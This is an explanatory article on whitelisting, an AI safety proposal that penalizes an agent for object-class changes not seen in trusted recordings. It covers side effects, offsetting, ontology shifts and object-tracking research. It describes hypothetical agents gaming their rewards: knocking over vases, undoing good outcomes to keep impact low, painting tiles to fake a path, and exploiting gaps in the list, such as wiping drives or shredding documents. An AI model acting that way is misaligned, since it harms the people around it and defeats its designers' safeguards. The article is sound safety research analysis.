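# Whitelisting: letting an AI agent cause only the kinds of change it has seen approved

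## The problem of side effects and the idea of listing allowed changes

In AI safety research, whitelisting is a proposed way to keep an AI agent from doing damage that nobody asked for. The agent has a list of the kinds of change it may cause in the objects around it, such as wheat becoming flour, and is penalized for causing any other kind. A program can compile the list from recordings of changes that the designer accepts as harmless. Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed the method on 16 June 2018 in *Worrying about the Vase*, a post on the forum LessWrong with an accompanying paper and Python code. The vase in the title comes from an example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper on accidents in machine learning.

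### The box and the vase

A designer wants a robot to move a box from one side of a room to the other, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over, because that is quicker than going around it.

In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) acts, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behavior over many attempts to increase the total reward. The situation at a given moment is the state, and the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state is its policy.

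Suppose that delivering the box earns 20 points and each step subtracts 1. The straight route takes 5 steps and breaks the vase, for a total of 15. The route round the vase takes 7 steps, for a total of 13. An agent that has learned to collect the larger total breaks the vase, because the score doesn't count the damage. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the others, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh a major disruption elsewhere.

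The 2018 post treats reward as a statement of the agent's goal. In a note now at the top of the post on his site, TurnTrout calls this a misconception and says that reward mostly sets how strongly each experience changes the agent during training. Describing reward as the goal probably does little harm for the small learners in this literature, which pick the action with the highest estimated total reward.

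The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasts it with a cooking robot breaking eggs for an omelette. Breaking the eggs is not a side effect because the robot cannot make an omelette without doing so, whereas the first robot could have walked round the vase.

One remedy is an impact measure, a rule that scores how much the agent changes the world, so that the designer can subtract the score from the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form. At each step the agent receives

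task reward − λ × deviation

where the deviation is some measure of how far the actual state lies from a baseline, the course of events with which the designer compares it. The penalty weight λ sets the price. If a broken vase counts as a deviation of 1 and λ is 10, the straight route in the illustration drops from 15 to 5 and the robot goes round. If λ is 1, the straight route still earns 14 against 13, and the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a price to an absolute ban because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much anyone wanted it.

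### Why a list of forbidden changes stays incomplete

A designer can deduct points from a robot for breaking the vase. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every such disruption. Turner starts from the same observation.

*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, adds two reasons to think that more effort would not complete the list of bad changes. First, which changes are bad depends on human values, and these have no short description from which a designer could generate the entries. Second, an agent that gains new abilities can affect things that were out of its reach when the designer wrote the list, and those things are the most likely to be missing from it.

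Amodei and colleagues think it is wasteful to have the designer of each task handle side effects separately, since very different jobs have similar side effects. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, and a general solution could carry over from one to the other.

### Charging the agent for all change

The opposite approach needs no list, because it penalizes the agent for any change. The crudest version penalizes the distance between the present state and the starting state. Amodei and colleagues reject this because the agent would also resist changes caused by nature and other people. They consider it somewhat better to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had been passive. Even then, someone has to define "passive" (a robot that stops dead while carrying a heavy box is not being passive) and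 choose how to describe the state, since a spinning fan can count as constant or as always changing, depending on the description.

Turner's example of a distance measure is total particle displacement, which adds up how far every particle has moved, either from where it was or from where it would have been had the agent done nothing. He lists about eight faults in measures of this type, and his argument depends mainly on two of them.

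A penalty based on distance from a baseline treats preventing a change the same as causing one. If a vase would have broken without the agent, saving it is penalized as much as breaking a vase that would otherwise have been safe. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a small simulated environment where a vase rides on a conveyor belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for lifting the vase off, but because the vase is broken in the baseline, the agent is then penalized at every later step for keeping it intact. It scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is what agents trained with this kind of penalty did. This behavior is called offsetting. Turner gives the more extreme example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved to keep its overall impact low.

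The other fault is that the measure counts particle displacement everywhere, not just in the room or on Earth, so distant and random events dominate it. Arbital's article explains that weather is chaotic, so almost any action, even the flap of a butterfly's wing, eventually moves all the air in the atmosphere to somewhere it would not otherwise have been. An agent choosing between two plans responds only to the difference between their scores. If one plan scores 1,000,003 units of displacement and the other 1,000,004 (invented figures again), the penalty hardly affects the choice, even if the second plan includes deliberately causing a hurricane.

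Turner's remaining complaints are more practical. The measure is hard to compute, the designer cannot adjust it before or after deployment, and it offers no way to preview what the agent would prefer.

Particle displacement is an easy measure to criticize. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a more careful one, which scores how many states the agent has made harder to reach than they would have been in the baseline. Turner called it a step in the right direction but said it would not work if taken literally, because entropy may make it impossible to restore the exact arrangement of the universe. His objections are much stronger against distance measures than against this one.

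### Allowing a few changes

Turner's answer was to turn the problem round: "allow a few effects, and penalize everything else." The proposal has four steps.

1. The agent splits what it perceives into separate objects and gives each object a probability for every object class, such as chair, phone or computer.
2. A program goes through the trusted data, the recordings whose changes the designer accepts as harmless, and notes every transition in them, that is, every change of an object from one class to another. These transitions form the whitelist.
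3. When the agent does something that shifts its estimate of what an object is, and the whitelist does not contain that transition, the agent incurs a penalty in proportion to the shift.
4. The designer subtracts the penalty from the ordinary task reward.

In the discussion under the post, Turner wrote the result as a new reward function:

R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and W is the whitelist. The result is still a reward function, so a designer can use it with many existing reinforcement learning methods.

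The robot with the box now has a reason to go round the vase. No recording in its trusted data shows vase → shards, so it loses points for that transition, and nobody had to think of forbidding it. Turner's agent mostly went round the vase in a small test in toy grid worlds. The cooking robot may break eggs if its trusted data include somebody cooking. In the scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, only the size of the reward separates breaking eggs from breaking the vase. An entry on the whitelist holds everywhere, however, so a robot that may break eggs in the kitchen can also break them on a supermarket shelf without penalty.

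Each whitelist entry allows a change in only one direction, so allowing wheat → flour does not allow flour → wheat. This avoids the symmetry problem that distance measures have. The agent can move objects without penalty as long as they remain the same kind of thing. For example, it can lift a vase off a conveyor belt, but it loses points if it lets the vase break.

Turner wrote that whitelisting has none of the faults on his list, but this is overstated for at least two of them, distant events and offsetting. For distant events, he suggested whitelisting the relevant transitions so that the agent would not be penalized for supernovae, then conceded that this only partly solves the problem. A commenter doubted that whitelisting avoids offsetting. Curing a disease lengthens lives, which has further consequences, and unless the whitelist covers the important ones, the agent still has a reason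 to cancel out the good it has done. Turner replied that this problem came from the agent's tendency to prevent other people's changes as well as its own, and that removing the tendency would remove the problem. Until then, he expected the agent to cure people of cancer and then put them in stasis. By 2019, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, he thought "how different are these world states?" was the wrong question to start from.

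### The same rule in computer security

Two days after the post appeared, Rohin Shah noted in *The Alignment Newsletter #11* (rohinmshah, 2018) that computer security has a similar preference for whitelists over blacklists, and a comment under the post makes the same point. In *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2011) classes passwords as whitelisting, because only people who know one get in, and antivirus software as blacklisting, because it lets everything through except programs on a list of bad ones.

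The classic argument for the stricter rule is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers, which credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. The tutorial calls it "fail-safe defaults", meaning that the system refuses access unless some rule grants it. If a designer makes a mistake in a rule that grants access, the system tends to refuse someone who should have got in, and that person soon complains, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

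The argument applies fairly well to the robot. If carrot → carrot slices is missing from the whitelist, the owner discovers the omission when the robot refuses to make the salad. With a list of forbidden changes that lacks vase → shards, the owner discovers the omission only after the vase is broken. Turner therefore wrote that an incomplete whitelist means missed opportunities but not unsafe behavior. This claim does not cover entries that should not be on the whitelist. According to IEEE's overview *Whitelists*, a list that is too narrow blocks legitimate activity, while one that is too broad degrades into a blacklist in practice.

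Security engineers also have an easier job because they can identify an approved program by its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, whereas a robot has to infer from its sensors whether the object in front of it is a vase. Most office computers also run a small, stable set of programs, while few homes are as stable. Finally, a security system blocks unlisted programs outright, while whitelisting only penalizes unlisted changes. Turner counted this last difference as an advantage, because an agent that can make an unlisted change for a large enough reward can still act when no perfect option exists. However, the protection is only as strong as the penalty weight λ, and in the illustration above, the vase still breaks when λ is 1.

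Penalizing changes that nobody has considered also makes sense only if such changes are more likely to do harm than good. Amodei and colleagues suggest that they are, because people have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random disturbance will usually make things worse.

### An extra precaution

Turner presented whitelisting as an impact measure, an "additional precaution" added to whatever reward the designer supplies, rather than as a way to give an agent good goals. He wrote in a footnote that even an ideal version would not align an otherwise unaligned agent, though the same is true of an off-switch. He was fairly confident that the method would help with safety in the short and medium term, but skeptical that it would keep working in far more capable systems.

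Such a precaution can sometimes guard against a badly written reward. In one of Turner's examples, an agent has to find the shortest path of blue tiles to a goal, and it has a can of blue spray paint. An ordinary agent may learn to paint the red tiles blue. If the whitelist lacks red tile → blue tile, the agent loses points for painting, even though the designer never foresaw the trick.

One commenter wondered whether avoiding side effects would matter in the long run. The commenter argued that an agent cannot carry out orders such as "make money" or "win this war" without causing many side effects, so it needs a detailed model of which ones its user would accept, and an agent with such a model doesn't need a separate penalty. Turner answered that this assumes the agent is already fully aligned with its user. Designers may not know whether it is, so they may also want off-buttons and impact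 measures. The commenter took this to mean a second line of defense, and pointed out that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* presents avoiding side effects as a primary one. In that paper, however, Amodei and colleagues cautioned that good methods would not replace extensive testing or a designer's attention to how each particular system might fail.

Turner's answer seems right as far as it goes, but another commenter pointed out that adding a backup to an agent that already behaves well should not make that agent behave badly. This commenter thought whitelisting failed that test because of what Turner had called clinginess, the agent's incentive to prevent changes caused by other people and by nature as well as its own.

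## Describing the world as objects that change class

Whitelisting penalizes an agent for unlisted changes, and it defines a change using the probabilities that the agent assigns to each object's possible classes. For example, the agent might give an object in the room a probability of 0.5 of being a chair, 0.3 of being a phone and 0.2 of being a computer. These probabilities always add up to 1, so any probability that one class loses goes to the others. A transition is a movement of probability from one class to another.

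Suppose a robot's elbow catches a vase (the figures are an illustration):

| | Vase | Bowl | Shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The probability of shards rose by 0.90, of which 0.85 came from vase and 0.05 from bowl. If the whitelist contains neither vase → shards nor bowl → shards, the penalty is proportional to the full 0.90. Turner defines changes by the agent's estimates, so a better look at a dimly lit object also shifts probability between classes, even though the object hasn't changed. The penalty calculation has to allow for this.

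### Why the list contains changes and not things

A whitelist describes changes in the classes of objects rather than whole states of the world. Suppose a room has 10 objects, each of which can belong to any of 5 classes. The room has 5¹⁰ possible states, or nearly 10 million, and about 95 trillion ordered pairs of different states. But 5 classes allow only 20 transitions, few enough for a designer to read them all. Turner compares this to a Bayesian network, which replaces one huge table of joint probabilities with a few small ones. The list is short because it ignores everything else about the room, including whether it is a kitchen or a supermarket.

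A commenter on the post proposed sorting objects by permission: some the agent must leave alone, some it may handle as long as they still work, and some it may treat as it likes. Turner replied that his whitelist contains only transitions, not objects. This makes a practical difference, though the commenter couldn't see one. If a designer put shards on a list of allowed objects, the agent could make shards out of anything, including the vase, whereas a transition such as wheat → flour also specifies what the flour may be made from.

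### Why direction matters

Each whitelist entry covers a change in one direction only, so the designer of a repair robot can list shards → vase and leave out vase → shards. The robot is then penalized for breaking vases but not for mending them. If it breaks a vase and then mends it, the penalty for breaking it remains.

The size of the penalty still matters. If a robot earned 20 points for every vase it mended and lost 10 for every vase it broke, it could gain 10 points by breaking a vase in order to mend it. The whitelist would be scoring both changes as intended, but the designer would have set the penalty weight λ too low.

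One-way entries also make the list longer. To let a robot paint any tile any of five colors, a designer needs 20 entries, and a few demonstrations won't show them all. A program can't safely add the reverse of every transition it sees, because an entry doesn't show whether its reverse is harmless. A commenter gave the example of an AI that controls traffic lights, where permission to turn a red light green shouldn't imply permission to turn a green light red. Turner accepted this drawback, and expected that a version of the whitelist based on similarity between objects would reduce the penalty for color changes missing from the demonstrations, but not remove it.

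### How finely to divide the world

Turner calls the set of objects and classes an ontology. He lists requirements for it but does not claim that any agent's ontology meets them. The world must divide into separate objects, the classes must capture the vast majority of harmful side effects directly or indirectly, and the ontology must stay in place.

How broadly the designer defines the classes determines which changes the agent can be penalized for. If a single class called "pottery" covers both vases and shards, breaking a vase doesn't change its class, so the agent isn't penalized. If full, half-full and empty vases are separate classes, watering the flowers changes the vase's class, and that transition needs its own whitelist entry. With k classes there are k(k − 1) possible transitions, so 20 classes give 380 and 200 classes give 39,800. Narrow classes are probably safer, since their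 errors mostly make the robot refuse harmless tasks such as watering the flowers. The designer wants the boundary between two classes to fall where somebody would mind the difference. Choosing the classes therefore involves describing much of what people care about, which whitelisting is supposed to make unnecessary.

Another choice is the level at which the agent picks out objects. Turner assumes that the agent need not identify a forest, a tree in it and the bark of that tree all at once. The level matters a great deal because the penalty depends on how much probability moves per object, and no level gives an obviously right penalty. Suppose an agent clears a forest of 1,000 trees. If it tracks the forest as one object, about one unit of probability moves from forest to bare ground, the same as for one broken vase. If it tracks each tree, about 1,000 units move. If it tracks all three levels,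 it incurs penalties for the bark, the tree and a small part of the forest each time it fells a tree, which counts the same damage more than once.

Turner also doubts that fields and the sky are objects at all, and thinks the agent need not represent everything. *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) offers one way to handle them, with a model that represents the world much as Turner describes it. The model gives each candidate object a class label and a separate probability of being a real object rather than, for example, part of the background. A whitelisting agent could use that probability to leave the sky out of the penalty.

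But then the agent could fill the sky with smoke without incurring a direct penalty. Turner answers that the ontology can describe such harm indirectly, since pollution usually ends up changing things that the agent does track. This seems plausible for smoke that kills nearby trees, but less so for harm that takes years to show, because the penalty affects the agent's choice only if the agent foresees the damage.

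### Learning the objects from images

Turner wrote in 2018 that a designer could do most of this with existing deep networks for outlining and tracking objects. Researchers have since put a lot of work into programs that find objects without labels. Many use slot attention, which starts with a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers. The program divides the weight of each image patch among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so the slots compete for patches. Each slot then becomes an average of the patches, weighted by its share of each. The program repeats these steps a few times, ideally until each slot corresponds to one object. Later versions, which *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) briefly reviews, keep a slot on the same object from one video frame to the next.

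Slots may not be the best tool for this. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) compared them with segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from images that already have outlines. The test scenes held 11 to 23 scanned objects each, and the score measured how well the best outline for each object fitted it, with 100 as a perfect fit. The best slot method scored 29.9 and the segmentation model Segment Anything scored 69.7. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved but picking out the relevant one is not. In one of their image classification tests, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 95.2% when the program used the correct answer to choose among the outlined objects, but fell to 88.6% when it had to choose by itself. A whitelisting agent has an easier job because it doesn't need to find the one important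 object, though it still has to decide which outlines are worth tracking.

Separating objects poorly also makes an agent perform worse. Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, trained agents to push a T-shaped block to a target, varying only the quality of the slots. Success rates rose with slot quality (a correlation of 0.96), then leveled off. The agent succeeded 74.7% of the time with an encoder that split objects across several slots and mixed them with the background, and 84.7% of the time with a cleaner one. The effect on whitelisting would probably be worse, because a vase spread over three slots would be treated as three objects, none of which looks much like a vase.

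Every agent in the study, with or without slots, failed when the researchers changed the shape of the objects, because a different shape slides and turns differently when pushed. An agent that is supposed to avoid vase → shards has to predict what its push will do to a vase of a shape it hasn't seen, which is the sort of prediction these agents got wrong. This experiment didn't test whether an agent notices breakage.

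The whitelist needs names for objects, and neither slots nor outlines come with them. Madan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *HSA* that images alone can't supply the names, because category names are "human constructs, not visual patterns". Two cars may look quite different, and only a label puts them both under "vehicle". Their model divides a photograph at three levels at once: foreground and background, categories, and individual objects. They trained it on a set of images, 10% of which had labels. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, its groupings scored 69.0, 55.2 and 47.1 at the three levels, where 100 is perfect agreement with human labels and 0 is about chance. The best single-level models with the same share of labels scored 52.2, 43.1 and 37.1.

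So one model can describe a scene at several levels with a modest amount of labeling. However, it scores lowest on individual objects, the level whitelisting relies on most. These levels also don't settle how to describe a forest, since none of them divides a tree into its parts.

### Objects with attributes

Turner's agent describes an object only by its class. Other work in reinforcement learning gives each object a lasting identity and attributes that can change, so a door remains a door when it goes from closed to open. Researchers usually do this to speed up learning. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, used an object-based description to transfer what an agent had learned about how one task works to other tasks without further training. They did this in a taxi game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

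The model in *Efficient Exploration and Discriminative World Model Learning with an Object-Centric Abstraction* (GX-Chen, Marino and Fergus, 2024) is probably the closest relative of a whitelist in this literature. In the main experiments, the agent was given a mapping from raw observations to a set of item-attribute pairs, such as (potion, in inventory). It was also given a set of ready-made skills, each designed to give one item one new attribute. With N items and m attributes, there are N × m of these skills.

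The agent then had to learn which attempts succeed. It explored without outside reward, favoring combinations it had rarely tried, and trained a neural network to predict the probability that a given skill would work in a given situation. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this as asking "can I change this item to have this attribute?" Most changes were impossible, which left a small set of reliable ones, and the agent could reach a goal by finding the sequence of them most likely to succeed. In a crafting game and a set of dungeon puzzles, it needed about a tenth as much experience as Dreamer-v3, a strong rival given the same description of the world.

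The agent learned which changes are possible, while a whitelist contains only those that are permitted. In the crafting game, an agent can fell every tree on the map, and the learned model doesn't specify whether it should. The two would combine well, since an agent could use the model to predict what its plan will do and the whitelist to work out the penalty.

The model assumes that each attempt changes either the intended item or nothing. When the agent chops a tree to get planks, the planks go from absent to in inventory, and the tree goes from in the world to absent, but the model predicts only the change to the planks. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this omission hardly matters for reaching goals, since the agent looks again and replans after every step. It is a serious problem for avoiding side effects, because the loss of the tree is the side effect and the agent discovers it only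 afterward.

The researchers also tried learning the parts they had supplied. Reinforcement learning produced usable skills. To learn the mapping, they trained a network on 100,000 steps of play labeled by the handwritten mapping. The learned mapping made some mistakes, but the agent did about as well with it. They say the main limitation is the need for labeled data, and they leave the automatic discovery of items and attributes as an open problem.

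Attributes are useful for a whitelist because they can record where things are. One example in the paper is a kitchen robot with six items (drawer, bag, oven, box, bread, can) and six attributes (open, closed, on table, in bag, in drawer, in oven). Moving the bread into the drawer is then a change, which a whitelist could allow or leave out. If every item keeps its identity, there are 180 possible changes. If the designer instead makes each combination a class, such as "bread on table", there are 36 classes and 1,260 transitions, most of them nonsensical, such as "bread on table" becoming "can in oven".

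### Harm that leaves every object in its class

Without such attributes, Turner's agent can put things anywhere. The commenter who suggested sorting objects by permission gave the example of a book, which a robot may pick up but shouldn't leave out of its owner's reach. Turner answered that "out of reach" depends on who is reaching, and that seriously harmful moves tend to cause some other unlisted transition, as when an agent puts people into space without protection. The commenter replied that people often drop things where nobody can get them back. Turner admitted that he hadn't thought of this and was inclined to leave it to the agent's ordinary reward, arguing that if the agent's values have nothing to do with ours, we may have much worse problems than misplaced items. This isn't a very good answer, since an impact measure is meant to cover what the reward leaves out.

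Turner himself gave the example of an agent that passes a powerful magnet over a hard drive. This destroys the data, but the agent incurs no penalty because the drive is still a drive. He wrote that whitelisting is "wholly unable" to capture the importance of information stored in a system, and he saw no sensible way to represent it. "Wholly" may be too strong here, because a designer could add a class for blank drives and have the robot try to read the drive, so that readable drive → blank drive becomes a transition like any other. That wouldn't catch an agent that alters one figure in a spreadsheet, because the drive stays readable and has far too many possible contents to list as classes.

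People's knowledge can change in the same invisible way. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) uses the term in its title for unrequested changes to what people or other agents know or believe. If a robot moves the scissors, their owner may still believe they are in the drawer, or may not know where to look. Even a true belief can do harm. In one of the paper's examples, a virtual assistant correctly tells Bob that the mall is open, so he goes there during a pandemic and catches the disease.

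They tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot takes utensils and dishes out of two cupboards, cooks a meal and leaves. A person who hasn't seen any of this then comes in to fetch something. An ordinary robot put everything away in the nearer cupboard because that was quicker, and the person lost 7 points looking for the dishes. In a variant where the person checks only one cupboard, the person never finished the task. No dish broke, so Turner's agent would have had no reason to act differently. In another variant, the robot knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slipped and lost 10 points. A whitelist could catch this only if the designer had thought to make standing and fallen signs separate classes.

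Klassen and colleagues' robot avoided leaving the person worse off in all five of their experiments. When it finished its task, it received an additional reward based on how well the person could be expected to do from there, given what the person had and hadn't seen. It put each item back where it had found it and walked round the sign. This took more than a list, because the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand and gave them to the robot. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) said that effects on beliefs may be more dangerous than physical ones, since we can see a broken vase and respond to it but can't inspect what is in somebody's head. A whitelist that treated beliefs as objects would fail for the same reason. A robot can look at a vase and estimate its class, but it has to infer from behavior whether someone still thinks the dishes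 are in the right-hand cupboard.

### When the floor becomes tiles

These gaps all exist from the start, but another can appear later if the agent revises its ontology. Turner gives the example of a tiled floor. The whitelist doesn't contain floor → tiles, so an agent that breaks up the floor is penalized. Then the agent learns more about the world and comes to see the floor as a collection of separate tiles. When it pulls one up, the tile is still a tile, so no probability moves between classes. The penalty is zero, although the whitelist hasn't changed and the damage is the same.

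This problem is generally called an ontological crisis. An agent changes the terms in which it describes the world, and its old goals no longer have a clear meaning in the new terms. Turner was at first fairly optimistic about it. It seemed clear to him that the same world should get the same score under the old description and the new one. That requirement is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a way to meet it, and Turner thought it would be tricky to prove that a whitelist keeps its meaning even for someone who knew exactly which old classes correspond to which new ones. A designer could run the same recordings through both descriptions and compare the penalties. The trusted data would be little use for this, because they show only acceptable changes and not unacceptable ones such as someone tearing up a floor.

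Tracking both the floor and its tiles might help, but it would cause the same double counting as in the forest example. Even then, a floor missing one tile still looks very much like a floor, so the penalty for losing the first tile would be small.

The blunter remedy is to stop the ontology from changing. ObjectZero, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), finds objects with a pretrained, frozen encoder while the rest of the agent keeps learning. ObjectZero isn't a whitelisting agent, but a designer could build one the same way by adding a frozen classifier. The floor would then still count as a floor when the penalty was calculated, whatever the rest of the agent learned about tiles. This only works if the designer can identify one part of the system as the ontology, which a commenter under Turner's post was unwilling to assume. The robot also can't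 learn to recognize any kind of object that was missing when the designer froze the encoder, so it has to assign such an object to a class that doesn't fit.

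## Turning trusted examples into a list

A program builds the whitelist from the trusted data by following each object from frame to frame. When an object changes, the program records its most probable class before and after the change and adds this ordered pair to the list.

Rohin Shah's example of an entry is carrot → carrot slices. A hypothetical recording of somebody making a salad might also yield sealed bag → open bag, whole lettuce → torn lettuce and clean knife → dirty knife. The designer probably wasn't thinking of the knife, but without that entry the robot would lose points for dirtying one.

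The list also depends on how often the program compares frames. Suppose somebody slices a carrot and boils the slices into soup. A program that compares only the first and last frames records carrot → soup, and a robot with that list loses points when it slices the carrot. A program that compares frames every few seconds records carrot → carrot slices and carrot slices → soup, so the robot can cook the way the person did.

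### Following an object while it changes

Tracking programs rely heavily on an object's appearance, so they have most trouble when an object changes, which is the moment a whitelist has to capture. One object can also become several. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (2026) defines the task in nearly the form a whitelist needs. Given a video, a program should return a track for every object (its outline in each frame) and a list of transformations. Each transformation includes the frame where it happens, the set of tracks before it, the set of tracks after it, and a description in words. Using sets allows one carrot to become twelve slices, or flour and an egg to become dough. A whitelist of class pairs has to record the dough as two changes, flour → dough and egg → dough, which probably does little harm.

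TubeletGraph, an earlier system described in *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025), needs somebody to point out one object at the start. It follows that object and looks for new regions that could be its continuation, based on how near they are and how well they match in meaning. When it finds one, it treats this as a sign that the object has changed. It then outlines the object before and after the change, and prompts a multimodal language model to describe what happened and the result.

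These systems still miss most changes. *Efficient Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2026) reports that FluxGraph, a newer system, found 20.4% of the transformations in a set of test videos at the right time and 12.0% at the right time and place, about the same as TubeletGraph. It did much better at describing the resulting objects, with a score of 82.9.

Describing a change wrongly is a more serious error than missing it, because the whitelist then permits a change that never happened. Missing a change only leaves out an entry. If the score of 82.9 carried over to household recordings, roughly one new entry in six would be wrong. Most of the wrong entries would be changes no robot can bring about, such as carrot → candle, but an entry such as bowl → shards would permit the robot to break bowls.

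Losing sight of an object can also produce a false entry. Turner asked how a program can tell an object that has left the frame from one that has vanished. If somebody carries a vase out of view and comes back with a jug, a poor tracker may join the two tracks and record vase → jug. Turner worried more that the agent itself might start some damage, look away, look back, and mistake what it sees for a new object.

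### What happened and what people approved

Turner's program records what happened in the trusted data. The alternative is to record what people have approved, whether or not it ever happened.

A list of every change in the recordings also permits the accidents. If the cook in the salad recording knocks a glass off the counter, the program adds glass → shards, and the robot can then break any glass in the house without penalty. The designer can miss slower accidents, such as a houseplant that wilts in the background over a week of recordings and adds living plant → dead plant. Leaving out every change that nobody made would keep the plant's entry off the list, but then the agent might try to stop ice from melting.

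Harmless changes that don't appear in the recordings stay off the list. For example, if everyone in the trusted data buys sliced bread, the robot loses points for cutting a loaf.

A list of approved changes assumes instead that people can think of the relevant changes beforehand and judge them from a description. A commenter on Turner's post pointed to *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, from Satinder Singh's lab, in which people specify which features of the world an agent may change. Turner liked the guarantee that the agent obeys such a list, but objected that somebody must first list every feature, and the number of features grows very quickly in a realistic environment. He also thought that anyone who had done this could, with little extra effort, say whether each change was good.

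He then asked how an agent outside a toy problem would know whether a door was open, since a door can be unlocked but closed, or slightly ajar. The question is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal, because his classifier has to make the same distinction.

*STATUS Bench* (Ukai, Kurita and Inoue, 2025) tests whether models that take both images and text can tell apart different states of the same object. It uses 404 pairs of video frames that differ only in an object's state, such as a slightly opened door and a fully opened one. For each pair, a model must choose a description for each image, an image for each description, and the correct account of the change from four options. Guessing would get all five answers right about 1.6% of the time. Without extra training, most of the models with downloadable weights did no better than chance by this measure, although many had high average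 scores on the separate tasks.

The newest of these models date from early 2025, and current ones probably do better. Still, this kind of inconsistency is a particular problem for a whitelist, because a program that labels the same door differently in two frames records a transition that never happened.

The two kinds of list are fairly easy to combine. The program can draft entries from recordings, and a person can then read the draft and remove bad entries, such as glass → shards. This catches recorded accidents that look bad when written down, but it doesn't add missing entries.

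### How much a few recordings cover

As an illustration, 50 classes allow 2,450 possible transitions. If a few videos show 12 of them, the list covers about 0.5%. Most of the others are impossible or unwanted, such as spoon → cat, but even if only 200 of the 2,450 were useful, the list would cover just 6% of those.

Xue, Ashutosh and Grauman (2023), in *Learning Object State Changes in Videos*, give some idea of what happens with far more data. They had a language model read the speech transcripts of 498,475 instructional videos about food and entertaining, looking for remarks such as "so just get your rotisserie chicken and shred it up". They kept the most frequent changes, which covered 20 kinds of change and 134 objects. The collection has only 409 of the 2,680 possible combinations, or 15%. Coverage is also uneven, with 55 objects for chopping and 6 for zesting.

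The videos must contain some rarer combinations that the researchers left out. Many of the missing combinations make no sense, but some are merely uncommon. The paper gives melting jaggery, an unrefined sugar, as an example of a rarely filmed change, and it is as harmless as melting butter.

Adding recordings makes the agent more useful but never safer, since each one can only lengthen the list. Suppose 1% of recordings contain an unnoticed accident. A set of 10 recordings then has about a 10% chance of including at least one accident, and a set of 500 has a 99% chance. The designer could have the program add a transition only if it occurs several times, which would exclude most accidents, along with the jaggery.

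Shah worried at first that whitelisting would have the same problem as symbolic AI, where people had to list far too many cases before a system could do anything realistic. He thought the method might scale if the list were learned from demonstrations and could extend to cases they didn't include.

Programs can already recognize a familiar change in an unfamiliar object. Xue and colleagues trained a separate model for each kind of change, so melting butter and melting chocolate were examples of the same change. They needed no hand-labeled training data, because an existing image-and-text model labeled each video frame by comparing it with phrases such as "whole chicken", "shredding chicken" and "shredded chicken". They discarded frames that matched no phrase clearly better than the others, or that appeared out of order, such as shredded chicken before whole chicken.

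They trained on 318 of the 409 combinations and held back the 91 rarest. Their models were told which change to look for and had to pick one frame from before the change, one from during it and one from after. The models were right 60.7% of the time for combinations from training and 58.2% for new ones. When the researchers instead gave every combination its own labels, this gap in accuracy grew from 2.5 points to 5.2.

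This would help a program label a change when the object is new to it, but it doesn't show whether the change is permissible. A robot that has seen people shred chicken and lettuce might recognize the shredding of a passport, but it shouldn't conclude that it is allowed to shred one.

### Chains of allowed changes

Turner wrote that the whitelist is "provably closed under transitivity", which means that if it allows a → b and b → c, it also allows a → c. An agent can change an object from a to b and then from b to c without a penalty at either step, even if nobody recorded a change from a to c.

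A commenter objected that this holds only if the agent can make both changes and the time and resources they take don't matter. For example, suppose the list contains white wall → bare wall and bare wall → blue wall. A robot that paints straight over the white is penalized. To avoid the penalty, it must strip the wall first, which takes much longer, and a robot without a scraper can't do it at all. Turner agreed that the missing entry could make the agent use more time or resources. He said his point was about preferences, because somebody who accepts a → b and b → c shouldn't reject a → c when it happens over time.

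The commenter suggested that the program add the missing entries. Whenever the list contains a → b and b → c, the program adds a → c, and it repeats this until nothing is left to add. The result is the transitive closure of the list. A computer can find it quickly, but it may be much longer than the original list. If 10 classes form a single chain, 9 recorded transitions become 45.

Turner's principle about preferences is less convincing when a class covers things of different value. Suppose one recording shows a clerk taking documents out of a folder to scan them, which yields folder of documents → loose sheets. Another shows somebody shredding misprints, which yields loose sheets → shreds. Both are harmless, but together they let a robot shred everything in the filing cabinet without penalty. People accepted shredding for misprints, but the list allows it for any loose sheets. Even without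 the transitive closure, the robot could do the same damage in two steps. Separate classes for documents and waste paper would help, if the classifier could tell them apart.

### Tiles and traffic lights

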